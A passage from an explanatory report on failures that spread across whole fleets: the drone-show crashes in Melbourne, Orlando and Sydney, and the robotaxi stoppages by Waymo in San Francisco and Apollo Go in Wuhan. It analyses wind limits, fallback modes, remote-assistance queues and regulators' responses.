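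The manufacturer, a Chinese company called Damoda, set a wind limit of 8 metres per second, or about 29 kilometres per hour.

### From take-off to the harbour

The drones were to rise into ten layers of 50 above the launch site, move out over the water, perform and return, all in about ten minutes. The recording shows how quickly this went wrong:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:30:15 | The lead pilot gives the launch command, which starts a ten-second countdown |
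| 15 seconds after take-off | 45 drones have errors for being out of position |
| Over the next 30 seconds | Another 78 drones go out of position |
| 18:31:11 | The fleet automatically starts moving to the show area |
| Within 30 seconds of that | More than half the drones have errors |
| 18:31:43 | The lead pilot orders the fleet to hold position, but has not selected any drones |
| 18:31:48 | A second hold command reaches every drone still in contact |
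| 18:32:30 to 18:32:50 | The computer loses contact with almost 400 drones |

The pilots noticed the trouble early. At 18:30:42 the copilot counted more than 50 T errors. The lead pilot had just seen "toilet bowling", pilots' slang for drones circling the point where they should hover. Six seconds before the fleet moved off, the lead pilot warned people nearby that drones might fall on them. But neither pilot stopped the show, and it could continue without anyone's approval. The copilot suggested a pause 25 seconds into the move, after drones at the top had begun falling into others.

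The failed hold command took up five seconds, which probably mattered much less than the half-minute before the move, when the fleet was still above the launch site and the wind was weaker.

Seven of the drones still in contact were continuing the show, so the lead pilot ordered them back. The last working drone returned almost ten minutes after the launch command. Divers later recovered 236 drones and left 191 in the harbour.

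### Wind, collisions and overloaded pilots

The wind was a shared cause of failure across the fleet. The wind speed shown on the control computer rose from 8.3 metres per second at the start of the move to 18.5 about 40 seconds later. The force of the wind grows roughly with the square of its speed, so the drones faced about five times the force they would have faced at their wind-speed limit.

A drone holds its position by tilting into the wind. This uses some of its thrust to resist the wind and leaves less to hold it up:

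lift = thrust × cosine of the tilt angle

The manufacturer found tilts of up to 53° in the flight logs, with the motors at full power. At 53°, only about 60% of the thrust acts upwards, so a drone needs about 1.7 times as much thrust as in a level hover to keep its height. The motors could not supply that much, so the drones sank. At the worst moment, 397 drones reported being out of position.

The figure of 18.5 metres per second is an estimate that the software calculated from the drones' tilt, motor speed and position errors. The software displays the highest value in the fleet, so most drones may have met less wind. The logs also came only from drones that had stayed dry, and the manufacturer analysed them despite its interest in the outcome. But an airport about 11 kilometres away recorded gusts of 13 to 15 metres per second, and wind is usually stronger higher up. The ATSB also considered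 sabotage. The drones' reported positions matched the camera footage, which makes false satellite signals unlikely, and the recording showed no unexplained commands.

Failure also spread from drone to drone through collisions. Cameras filmed drones falling from the upper layers and hitting others below, some of which might otherwise have stayed up. The ATSB gives no count of collisions, so the exact numbers lost to wind and to collisions are unknown. The wind probably brought down most of the drones, since nearly 400 were struggling with it at the same time. Wider gaps between the layers would have prevented some collisions but would not have given the motors more lift.

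The failing drones also overloaded the pilots. If a drone's autopilot failed, the emergency procedure was to order it back, then try to fly it by hand, and as a last resort land it in the water. The lead pilot had never seen more than one autopilot failure at a time, and now there were up to ten. Meanwhile, the copilot was dealing with a drone that had flown off, and about half a minute passed before the pilots shut down its motors.

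This overload came too late to explain most of the loss, but it shows the limits of rescuing drones one by one. If a pilot spent ten seconds on each of 400 drones, the last would wait more than an hour, but these drones could hover for 26 minutes at most.

### Why the fallback states did not save the fleet

Each drone had several fallback states, and all of them had drawbacks for a large fleet over water in a strong wind.

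The pilots' first choice was to have the drones hold position. This stops drones from flying further into trouble, and it might have worked after a software problem in calm air, but the drones could not hold position in this wind. Most of them sank while in hold mode and were still in it when the computer lost contact. The ATSB's summary attributes most of the descents to failsafe modes, but its detailed account of the recording shows no general change of mode. The screen therefore listed drones as holding position while they were falling. To know whether the command was working, a pilot would also have needed their height or their distance from the planned position.

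In return mode, a drone flies back to the launch site by itself. This is reasonable for one drone or a small group, but the ATSB considered multiple collisions likely if the whole fleet returned at once. The whole fleet also returns at the end of a show, but along paths programmed as part of the show.

A third mode lands each drone directly below its current position. Over the harbour, this meant losing the drone, because the model does not float. A landing command would have made far more sense before 18:31:11, when the drones were still over dry ground. The wind readout was then only slightly above the limit, so many drones could probably have landed under control, though some might have hit other drones or bystanders. The ATSB did not estimate how many drones an earlier landing would have saved.

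The last fallback was a geofence, a virtual boundary around the show. A drone that crossed it would automatically try to return, and if it stayed outside, its motors would shut off. At least 11 drones crossed the boundary. Shutting off the motors sacrifices the drone to protect the public, but it works only if no one is in the area where the drone might fall.

Operators call this area the exclusion zone. The Australian Traffic Network's table required a 70-metre zone for a show at the legal maximum height of about 120 metres, assuming the wind stayed within the drones' limit. The lead pilot set a zone of only 47 to 54 metres from a public jetty and raised the top of the show to 126 metres. The ATSB calculated that the zone should have been more than 100 metres for that height and twice the permitted wind. The wind that pushed drones over the boundary would also have carried them further as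 they fell. Investigators could not establish whether any drone left the exclusion zone, so the absence of injuries is weak evidence that the zone was large enough.

### A wind reading without an alarm

The control software showed the wind speed in the top right corner of the screen throughout the flight, but neither pilot knew it was there. Damoda had added this readout in version 3 of the software, which the operator received in April 2023. The readout gave no audible or visual warning when the wind passed the limit, so a pilot had to keep checking the number against the limit.

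The readout reached 8 metres per second at about the time of take-off. There were 85 drones with errors when it showed 9.9, and the fleet had not yet left the launch site. The lead pilot told investigators that the show would probably have ended when the wind reached the limit if someone had noticed the readout. This may be hindsight, since the same pilot did not stop the show after seeing drones circling and dozens of position errors. Still, a number above a published limit is a much clearer reason to stop than a set of errors that might have several causes.

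The ATSB recommended that Damoda add an alarm, but did not count its absence as a cause of the accident. It reasoned that an alarm would have had to alert the pilots both to a readout they did not know about and to the excessive wind, and that nobody could determine whether a nonexistent alarm would have done both. This seems overcautious, because the pilots would not have needed to know about the readout to understand a warning in the middle of the screen that the wind was above the limit. The software already displayed messages there when a command failed to reach a drone.

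The pilots did see the second warning, the position errors. But the software put these T errors in its least urgent category, so pilots were supposed to watch the affected drone and call it back only if it drifted further away. This is sensible advice for one drone with a weak motor. But if 85 drones drift within seconds of one another, they probably share a cause, and watching each one separately wastes the time left to act.

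An alarm could count the drones in error. With a threshold of 5% of the fleet, or 25 drones, it would have sounded no later than 15 seconds after take-off, about half a minute before the move over the water. It would work even if nobody had thought to measure the cause of the errors, though it would not identify that cause.

The pilots did not know about the wind readout because the company gave no formal training on version 3 of the software and relied on practice flights. A pilot could go up to two years between proficiency checks. At least one other pilot in the company knew about the readout, but the company had no process to make sure everyone did.

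### The decision to launch

The pilots had reason to worry about the wind before take-off. The night before, it had been well above the limit, so they had reduced a test of the show to ten drones hovering at ten metres. On the day, they measured 11 to 14 knots at ground level, against a limit of 15.6, and one gust reached 29. The last reading, 13 minutes before the launch, was 14 knots. The lead pilot pointed out that nobody had measured the wind at the height of the show.

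The checklist called for a reading every five minutes during the last half-hour, but only "if the pilot has capacity". The lead pilot had very little capacity that evening because the mast of a moored boat stood in the fleet's path and the whole show had to move. The lead pilot had never done this and needed help by telephone from a colleague, who called back eight minutes late. The move took up 18 of the last 30 minutes. The ATSB estimated that someone familiar with the process could have made the change in about five minutes.

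The copilot was out of practice, which left the lead pilot with extra work. But the copilot was also the company's chief remote pilot, and repeatedly said that conditions were good enough. The harbour authority had closed the water for only 15 minutes and had refused a later time. The client wanted a decision, and the company's new chief executive had come to watch. The company had never cancelled a show because of wind.

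The final item on the checklist was a question about how confident the lead pilot was, and the answer was "terrified". This may have been a joke, and the ATSB does not interpret it, but there was no agreed answer that would have stopped the launch.

Five weeks before the show, the company had updated its wind plan to let pilots check the wind by sending up a single drone first. The lead pilot did not know about this option, and neither checklist mentioned it. The ATSB thought it highly likely that a test drone would have met conditions like those that brought down the fleet.

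### Test flights and stopping points

The company now flies individual drones to test the wind before a show, and the crew decides at several points during the launch whether to continue. Two pilots fully approved by the regulator must operate every show, and nobody else may interrupt them at critical moments. The ATSB accepted the test flights as an adequate remedy, but also recommended a process to ensure that all pilots learn about future software changes. Damoda told investigators that a wind alarm was technically possible and under discussion, but by July 2025 it had not committed to adding one.

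A test flight with one drone can reveal that the wind is too strong before the other 499 take off, but it measures the wind only briefly and in a few places, and a gust can arrive later. A go/no-go point after take-off lets the crew use evidence from the whole fleet to decide whether to continue.

A fleet's default behavior matters when its crew is slow to act. In Melbourne, the fleet moved on unless someone stopped it, and two busy pilots took more than a minute after the first errors to do so. If the drones instead waited above the launch site for permission, a delay by the crew would leave them over dry ground. Waiting uses battery power, but these drones could perform for 16 to 18 minutes and the show lasted about ten, so they had enough power for a short pause. The ATSB does not specify whether the company's new stopping points work this way.

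### Orlando, December 2024

The next accident happened on 21 December 2024, at a show of 500 drones that the company Sky Elements launched at Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. The sky was clear and the wind was only six knots, so weather does not appear to have contributed. Drones collided soon after take-off, and some fell. One hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest. FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) reports that the boy needed open-heart surgery.

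The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes the preparations. About five drones did not accept their launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi, and all 500 drones were on the network about five minutes before the show. The crew then restarted the entire fleet and removed two drones that still had problems. Every other system showed green, but nobody had sent the drones the file with their final flight paths, and the show's position on the map was wrong. At take-off, the layers of drones rose unevenly.

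The board's final findings appeared in September 2026. According to WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), the board found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to centre the show over the actual launch site. The centre was about five metres off, so the software assigned drones to the wrong flight paths. A collision-free plan is safe only if each drone starts in its planned position, and here several drones crossed one another's paths on the way up.

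The pilot had also entered the wrong heading, which rotated the show by about 7°. Rotating a whole formation does not bring its drones closer together, but it can bring them closer to the audience. WDBO reported that the show shifted about 18 metres towards the spectators, which is how far a 7° turn moves a point 150 metres from the pivot.

The same rotation error also put the geofence's boundary too close to the audience, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, which is based on the operator's review of the logs. The geofence could not catch the mistake because it had moved with the flight paths. Twelve days earlier, Sky Elements had reduced its standard geofence buffer from five metres to one, but the pilot's laptop still had the old setting, which left even less room between the drones and the crowd.

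WDBO's account of the final findings does not mention the unsent file, so it is unclear how important investigators still think it is. According to the article, a correction to the show's centre reached only 498 of the 500 drones. The other two may be the ones the crew removed, in which case they had nothing to do with the collisions, but this is not clear from the article.

In either version, wrong settings across much of the fleet caused the initial failure. Collisions then damaged drones that could still fly. The green indicators showed that the drones were ready, but not that their instructions were wrong. A second person could have compared the show's position on the map with the drones on the ground, but Sky Elements had no formal process for this check. It has since added one, along with more preparation time and training. The preliminary findings also suggest a point at which to stop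 the show, since the uneven layers were visible before the drones had formed their first picture.

After the collisions, the pilot let the show continue. Pausing it would have taken several steps, and the drones would then have had to return from the middle of their flight paths. According to the pilot, finishing the programme was the safest course for the audience and the drones. In calm air this was a reasonable choice, because the remaining drones could still follow the plan, but it kept roughly 450 drones in the air for the rest of a show that was too close to the crowd. They landed without further trouble, though this does not prove that stopping would have been worse.

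### Sydney, May 2026

On 25 May 2026, 89 of about 1,000 drones came down during a Vivid Sydney festival show over Cockle Bay in Sydney. The operator, Skymagic, attributed this to a change in radio conditions after take-off that made the drones' positioning less accurate. In SBS News' *The 'anomaly' that derailed Vivid Sydney's biggest-ever drone show*, the company describes two fallback states: some drones landed automatically because they could no longer rely on their position, while others reached the geofence and shut down. Skymagic said the problem had not appeared in testing, rehearsal or the final checks before take-off.

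Nobody was injured, but accounts differ on how close the drones came to people. The festival told SBS News that, to its knowledge, none had landed outside the exclusion zone. A witness quoted in Australian Aviation's *Earth-Bound* (2026) described one falling "within metres of people". Both accounts could be true if those people were just outside the zone. In a statement quoted by LBC (2026), Skymagic said all 89 drones fell into the water. But 83 fell into the harbour and six landed on boardwalks and a bridge, according to *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash* (Cove, 2026).

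The festival replaced its remaining drone shows with fireworks. The ATSB opened an investigation and expected to finish it in the last quarter of the year (ATSB, 2026). It does not appear to have published a final report by early December 2026, so the explanation of the cause still comes mainly from the operator's statement.

The three shows compare as follows:

| | Melbourne, 2023 | Orlando, 2024 | Sydney, 2026 |
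|---|---|---|---|
| Drones in the show | 500 | About 500 | About 1,000 |
| Drones lost | 427 (85%) | About 48 (10%) | 89 (9%) |
| First cause | Wind above the drones' limit | Wrong position and heading | Radio disturbance, according to the operator |
| Main response | Hold position | Continue the show | Automatic landings, then end the show |
| Injuries | None | One child, seriously | None |

The Orlando total is the sum of the drones that the company, the police and the NTSB accounted for, including five believed to be in the lake.

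Sydney's low share of losses might suggest that its fallback landings contained the failure, and the trade site DroneXL concludes that the failsafe worked. This is plausible, because a drone with a wrong position estimate may fly into another drone, and taking it out of the formation can prevent a collision. Nearly all the drones that came down were lost in the harbour, but their landings may have protected the rest.

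The radio disturbance may also have affected only part of the fleet. In GB News' *Onlookers run for cover as drones nosedive into Sydney Harbour*, a witness describes the first drones dropping on the southern side of the bay. If the disturbance was local, most of the other 900 or so drones might have survived under any fallback rule. DroneXL writes as if every drone had triggered its failsafe within seconds, which cannot be right if more than 900 stayed in the air.

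Landing is also risky when drones are flying at many heights. The show had formed a double helix, so a descending drone might pass close to others below, and one with a poor position fix might not descend in a straight line. The automatic landings could therefore have caused some losses as well as preventing others.

Melbourne is a poor comparison for judging Skymagic's emergency landings because the Melbourne drones lacked the power to stay in place. Skymagic reported a positioning problem, and most of its drones could still fly. More than 900 of them returned after the crew ended the show early. Skymagic has not explained how they avoided colliding, but the Melbourne fleet had no safe way to return on command. An orderly return for the whole fleet may have saved more drones than the emergency landings did.

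Investigators could resolve much of this from the flight data. They would need to know how many of the 89 drones landed automatically, how many shut down at the boundary and how many hit another drone, and how accurate the surviving drones' positions were. If the survivors had the same positioning trouble and kept flying, the landings may have been unnecessary. The case for automatic landing would be much stronger if the drones that landed had been about to drift into their neighbours. The ATSB plans to review video and telemetry, the status data that drones transmit in flight.

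## Robotaxi fleets that stopped in San Francisco and Wuhan

A robotaxi is a driverless car that carries paying passengers. Unlike a drone, it can stop without falling, so it usually stops when its software cannot determine how to proceed. Other drivers can usually get round one stopped car, but on 20 December 2025 in San Francisco and on 31 March 2026 in Wuhan, China, so many robotaxis stopped in traffic that they blocked major roads.

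### The San Francisco blackout

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the state's two robotaxi regulators, that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm.

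Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as a human driver should. Sometimes the car first sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross, and waits for the answer. The worker sends advice but does not steer the car.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the blackout, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the requests for confirmation came in a spike, which created a backlog. Waymo's filing and a reply from the city's transport agency, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), give the sequence:

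| Time on 20 December 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12:00 | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car out of the way |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
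| After 17:32 | A Waymo car blocks a fire crew on its way to another fire |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | The city receives more reports of trouble than at any other time that day |

According to Waymo, its cars had no notable problems with dark signals in the first few hours. But city records show that emergency dispatchers were phoning the company from about 3 pm, which suggests some trouble before the spike.

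Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. More than 96% of these ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the car. The county's transportation authority counts at least 63 such retrievals (SFCTA, 2026). It also mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this appears to confuse stops with cars. Together, the stops lasted at least 53 hours. Not all of them happened at dark signals, since some were due to ordinary traffic. The cars made up to 23 long stops for every 100 dark signals they crossed.

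Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo at first withheld the number of stops as a trade secret. Waymo voluntarily disclosed the number three weeks later, but at a city hearing in March it still declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic.

The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one bus or tram was delayed by 41 minutes. SFMTA considers these figures a significant undercount because its staff were busy keeping services running.

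Dispatchers called Waymo's telephone line for emergency services 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on it, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo told the March hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed its answers to these calls. The line had failed before on a smaller scale, in June 2025, when Waymo dealt with a problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

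Outside experts initially suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile network, leaving the cars unable to reach anyone. A Waymo spokesperson partly supported this in an email quoted by the website LightSource, blaming delayed confirmations on the scale of the outage "and its impact on local connectivity". In its filing to the regulator, however, Waymo attributed the delays only to the number of requests. This explanation is better supported, because Waymo gave it repeatedly and in a formal proceeding, but settling the matter would require a log of response times and dropped connections. The cause matters because extra staff would not help a car that has no signal.

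Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the event was an "operational management failure" and that the cars' software did not appear to have failed.

### How a queue for human reviewers can stop a fleet

Cars that work properly can still come to a standstill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 cars each ask for confirmation after every 3 minutes of driving. Fifteen reviewers who take 30 seconds per request can together answer 30 requests a minute.

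If no car had to queue, each would drive for 3 minutes and spend half a minute with a reviewer. The fleet would then send about 86 requests a minute, nearly three times as many as the reviewers can answer. A queue therefore forms. It stops growing only when so many cars are waiting that the others send just 30 requests a minute. The throughput formula for warehouse robots gives the time between one car's requests:

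300 cars ÷ 30 requests per minute = 10 minutes

Each car drives for 3 of those minutes and waits for the other 7. At any time, about 90 cars are moving and 210 are standing still.

The table shows how this changes if one of the numbers is different:

| Fleet | Requests answered per minute | Cars moving | Cars standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30 | 90 | 210 |
| 30 reviewers instead of 15 | 60 | 180 | 120 |
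| 150 cars instead of 300 | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| A request every 30 minutes instead of every 3 | 10 | 295 | 5 |

The same 15 reviewers can easily keep up if each car sends a request only every 30 minutes. If cars send requests every 3 minutes, the reviewers could still handle 105 cars, with 90 of them moving, as long as the requests were evenly spaced. The other 195 cars in the original example therefore only lengthen the queue. Taking cars off the road early in an overloaded fleet reduces the number moving by very little.

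The overload also begins abruptly. With 300 cars, the reviewers can keep up as long as each car drives for at least nine and a half minutes between requests. If that interval suddenly drops to three minutes, about 200 cars are standing still within ten minutes. Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after the number of requests rose.

A threshold like this could explain why the cars drove among dark signals for five hours before the backlog formed. Waymo has not explained why the requests rose at about 5 pm. Sunset at about that time may have made dark junctions harder to judge, but heavier traffic could have had the same effect. Outsiders also do not know how close the real fleet was to the example, because Waymo declined to tell the March hearing how many remote workers it had per car.

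### Cars that block other cars

The example leaves out the space that waiting cars take up on the road. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others. He argues that someone clearing such a jam may have to free certain cars first, or several at once. This is difficult if the operator treats each car as independent instead of as part of a larger system.

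Suppose car A in the example receives permission to cross, but it is blocked by car B, whose request is 150 places further back in the queue. The reviewers need five minutes to reach B's request. By then the junction may have changed, so A may have to send a second request, which makes the queue longer. Smith suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays grow well beyond what a staff shortage would cause.

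A reviewer who could see that car B was blocking car A would answer B first. A warehouse server can use its dependency graph to find which robots are blocking others. A robotaxi operator could build a rough graph from its cars' positions, but it would be incomplete because human drivers also block the cars and do not report their plans.

A quarter of the 42 incidents in the city's records involved more than one driverless car. In KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026), Sam Gebler, the president of the local firefighters' union, said that when Waymo cars travel in a long line and the first one is stuck, "the rest turn into paperweights". The records and Gebler's account are good evidence that cars blocked one another, but not of how often, because the city can't access Waymo's data on where each car stopped and for how long.

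The failure spread in three ways. The power cut affected much of the fleet at once, the requests overloaded the reviewers, and the waiting cars then blocked others that might otherwise have kept moving.

### Waymo's changes and the jam of 4 July 2026

When Waymo suspended its service, it directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* quotes a message from that evening with the reasoning for pulling over: "Given congestion pull over may be best at times." Returning in waves also keeps hundreds of cars from arriving at the depots at once.

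The suspension didn't clear the streets immediately. The city received reports most often in the two hours afterwards, though some may have been about cars that had stopped earlier. Cancelling rides prevents new trips, but a car already waiting at a junction still needs an answer, a tow truck or a person to drive it away.

Waymo staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests about dark signals. A sudden rise in such requests triggers an internal alert. By March, the company had also introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first and trained its hotline staff further. Waymo said that the confirmation checks dated from its early deployment and that it was now adapting them to the size of its fleet.

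Marking a blackout could be very effective. In the example, if each car sent a request every 30 minutes instead of every 3, the queue would disappear without any new staff. But marking the blackout helps only if the cars are sending requests because of dark signals.

The next big jam, on 4 July 2026, had a different cause. More than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the Independence Day fireworks, launched from the Golden Gate Bridge, which was closed to traffic. As the crowds left, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the Presidio, the park at the bridge's southern end, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). KQED reports that more than 30 were stuck in the only car park for the show and blocked it for hours.

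Some of the cars then ran out of charge. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that they stopped in the middle of the road, and that Waymo's staff and the fire department needed several hours to get into the jam and clear them. Waymo confirmed that batteries had died in the heavy traffic (KQED, *'Waymo' Coordination Needed*, 2026).

Battery charge is a form of slack because it lets a robotaxi wait without getting stranded. The car's computers and sensors use charge even when it is standing still, and once the battery is empty, remote workers can't help. The stranded car prolongs the jam, which drains the batteries of the cars behind it. An operator could reduce this risk, which a blackout alert does not address, by sending only well-charged cars to a large event or limiting the number of cars in an area with few exits.

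Remote help may also have been short again. Many people in the area lost mobile service. Koopman told ABC7 that a car without a connection cannot get help, and that Waymo has only "a few dozen" remote assistants, too few for 100 cars stuck at the same time. This is an outsider's estimate, and nobody has published a count of the requests for help that evening.

The crowds would have caused heavy traffic even without robotaxis. The city's own buses were overwhelmed, and the SFMTA apologised. Waymo said "several" vehicles were disrupted, while Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote in a letter that driverless cars had stopped in traffic lanes, blocked key streets and trapped shuttle buses. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), Lurie also cited reports that the manual controls emergency workers can use to move a Waymo car had not worked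 as designed.

The July jam did not test the December changes, so it is not evidence that they failed. But Waymo had mainly prepared for another blackout, and its fleet was still vulnerable to other events that stop many cars in one place. In November 2026, several Waymo cars stalled when heavy rain flooded San Francisco's streets, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026).

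### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

The Chinese internet company Baidu runs Apollo Go, a robotaxi service with one of its largest fleets in Wuhan. At 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026, Wuhan police began receiving reports that Apollo Go cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin reports that the Wuhan fleet has more than 1,000 cars, so about a tenth may have stopped.

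Some cars stopped on fast ring roads, and other drivers rear-ended a few of them. Nobody was injured. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into the traffic.

*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes the experience of one passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. Lu said that repeated calls to customer service went unanswered. After about half an hour, an automated message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency system responded, and a 20-minute journey took nearly two hours.

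Another passenger pressed the emergency button several times, but the system hung up each time, and the passenger reached customer service only after more than 20 calls, according to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng). A passenger quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reached a person within seconds of pressing the button, learned of a network fault, and got out. Baidu's helpline was probably overloaded, like Waymo's, although the cars had already stopped by then.

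### What is known about the cause

The police preliminarily attributed the stoppage to a "system failure", without specifying whether the fault was in the cars, the network or Baidu's servers.

Several reports suggest that the fault was in the connection between the cars and Baidu's central system. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown in this connection was more likely than a failure of the driving software. In July, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* stated as fact, without giving a source, that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a rule that made them stop where they were. Customer service had told passengers about a network fault on the night of the stoppage, so the later reports may all be repeating that explanation rather than independently confirming it.

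A city transport official promised on 2 April that the findings would be made public. In early September, FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had fixed. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no official explanation.

If the cars did lose contact, this was a common-cause failure, and the fallback rule that a disconnected car should stop caused much of the harm. Each car may have behaved as its designers intended. An engineer who disconnected one car on a test track would have seen it stop safely and might have approved it. The same rule is dangerous when one fault disconnects 100 cars, some of them on elevated roads.

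The remedy in Wuhan would also differ from the one in San Francisco. More reviewers could have shortened Waymo's queue, but they could not have helped cars that had lost contact. Those cars would have needed a second connection or the ability to reach a safer place on their own. Lu's car did eventually leave the main carriageway, so at least one car could still drive.

Only about a tenth of the fleet stopped, which a lost connection alone would not explain. Many of the other cars may have been parked, or the fault may have reached only part of the network.

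### China's suspension of new permits

Apollo Go stopped taking orders throughout Wuhan on 1 April. Later that month, China suspended new robotaxi licences nationwide, called for a review and barred companies from adding driverless cars to their fleets, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). Services in other cities could continue, so the restrictions mainly limited how many cars a future failure could affect.

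In June, officials finished the final draft of a mandatory national safety standard. It requires a car to handle unstable communications or failed remote assistance with its own on-board system. The requirement addresses the suspected cause in Wuhan, and a car that met it would also depend less on a queue like Waymo's.

San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that China began to allow new robotaxis again in July. By 3 August, passengers could order Apollo Go cars in three Wuhan districts. FintecDaily describes this as a limited trial on simpler roads away from the city centre, and in one of the districts users waited a long time without getting a car. Starting with a small area reduces the harm another stoppage could do. But no cause has been published for the earlier stoppage, so outsiders cannot judge whether another has become less likely.

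### When a car should stop

Stopping is sensible for a single car when its software is uncertain. If the software has misjudged a dark junction, driving on could kill someone within seconds, whereas waiting usually delays people by a few minutes. Robotaxis can also keep driving when they should stop. In November 2026, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on freeways because of an "imminent hazard", after encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

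Disruption grows faster than the number of stopped cars. On a street with two lanes in each direction, traffic can pass one stopped car, but a second one beside it blocks that side of the road. An ambulance can detour around one blocked street, but the next street may be blocked too. The stopped cars also rely on the same reviewers and tow trucks, so each is likely to stay stopped longer.

Whether the confirmation checks were worth the disruption depends on how often they prevent a crash. If they prevent one crash in every 100,000 crossings of a dark junction, 7,000 crossings without them would have had about a 7% chance of a crash. That risk has to be weighed against an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late and a stopped car that hindered two fire crews. If reviewers almost always agree with the car, the checks prevent far fewer crashes and are hard to justify during a blackout. Waymo must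 have figures on how often its reviewers disagree with the car, but it does not appear to have published them.

Besides driving on or stopping in the lane, a car in trouble can pull over to the roadside, which Zhu argues it should ideally do. Smith wants the industry's standard for automated driving to set a minimum for the "minimal risk condition", the safe state a car must reach when it cannot continue. In that standard, a level 4 car reaches this state without human help, while a level 3 car may rely on a person to take over. Smith says a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3.

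Pulling over would have helped in many of these cases, but it needs space. An elevated road may have no shoulder, and in the Presidio the roads were already full. Kerb space can also run out if hundreds of cars need it at once.

A time limit is another possible compromise. Suppose the 300 cars in the earlier example wait no longer than a minute for an answer and then treat the junction as a four-way stop. About 75 cars would be standing at any time instead of 210. But the fleet would send 75 requests a minute and the reviewers could answer only 30, so 60% of the crossings would happen without a human check. This might be acceptable at a quiet junction, but not when the request is about a possible flooded road or fallen power line.

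### Testing a whole fleet

A small trial would not reveal the overload in the example. With 50 cars, the reviewers would receive about 14 requests a minute, less than half of what they can handle. They would be overloaded only if the fleet more than doubled. Waymo's confirmation checks likewise worked during smaller outages.

Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, therefore want operators to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that a fleet can handle an earthquake, and Cummings calls for backup remote operations in case of a catastrophic failure. Koopman also proposed to Axios that Waymo hold disaster drills at its test sites and invite city officials.

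San Francisco asked the state to require more of operators as their fleets grow. Under the SFMTA's proposal, operators would write emergency plans, consult local agencies about them, and update them when they added cars or entered new areas. They would also test the plans in tabletop exercises and, if a city asked, on the road. After the July jam, Lurie asked the state to make operators show before deployment that they are ready for major events. According to EVwire, they would have to show that they can remove disabled cars quickly, reroute their service in an emergency and cope with unusually heavy traffic.

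Some residents would prefer to keep robotaxis away from large events. Smith told ABC7 that this might work in the short term but is not a permanent solution, because people such as hospital staff still have to get to work.

Waymo told the regulator in January that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issues requiring new rules, because the company had already identified improvements. That argument weakened in July, when Waymo's cars blocked streets for a reason those improvements did not cover. The company does support a federal framework for driverless cars and common standards for working with emergency services.

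A federal bill that Representative Kevin Mullin announced in July 2026 would require response plans and a 24-hour hotline, and would let officials mark areas that driverless cars must avoid. It would also require the national road safety regulator to develop emergency standards. These measures would help officials deal with stopped cars, but they would not establish how many cars an operator can support when all of them need help at once, unless the standards include a test of the whole fleet.

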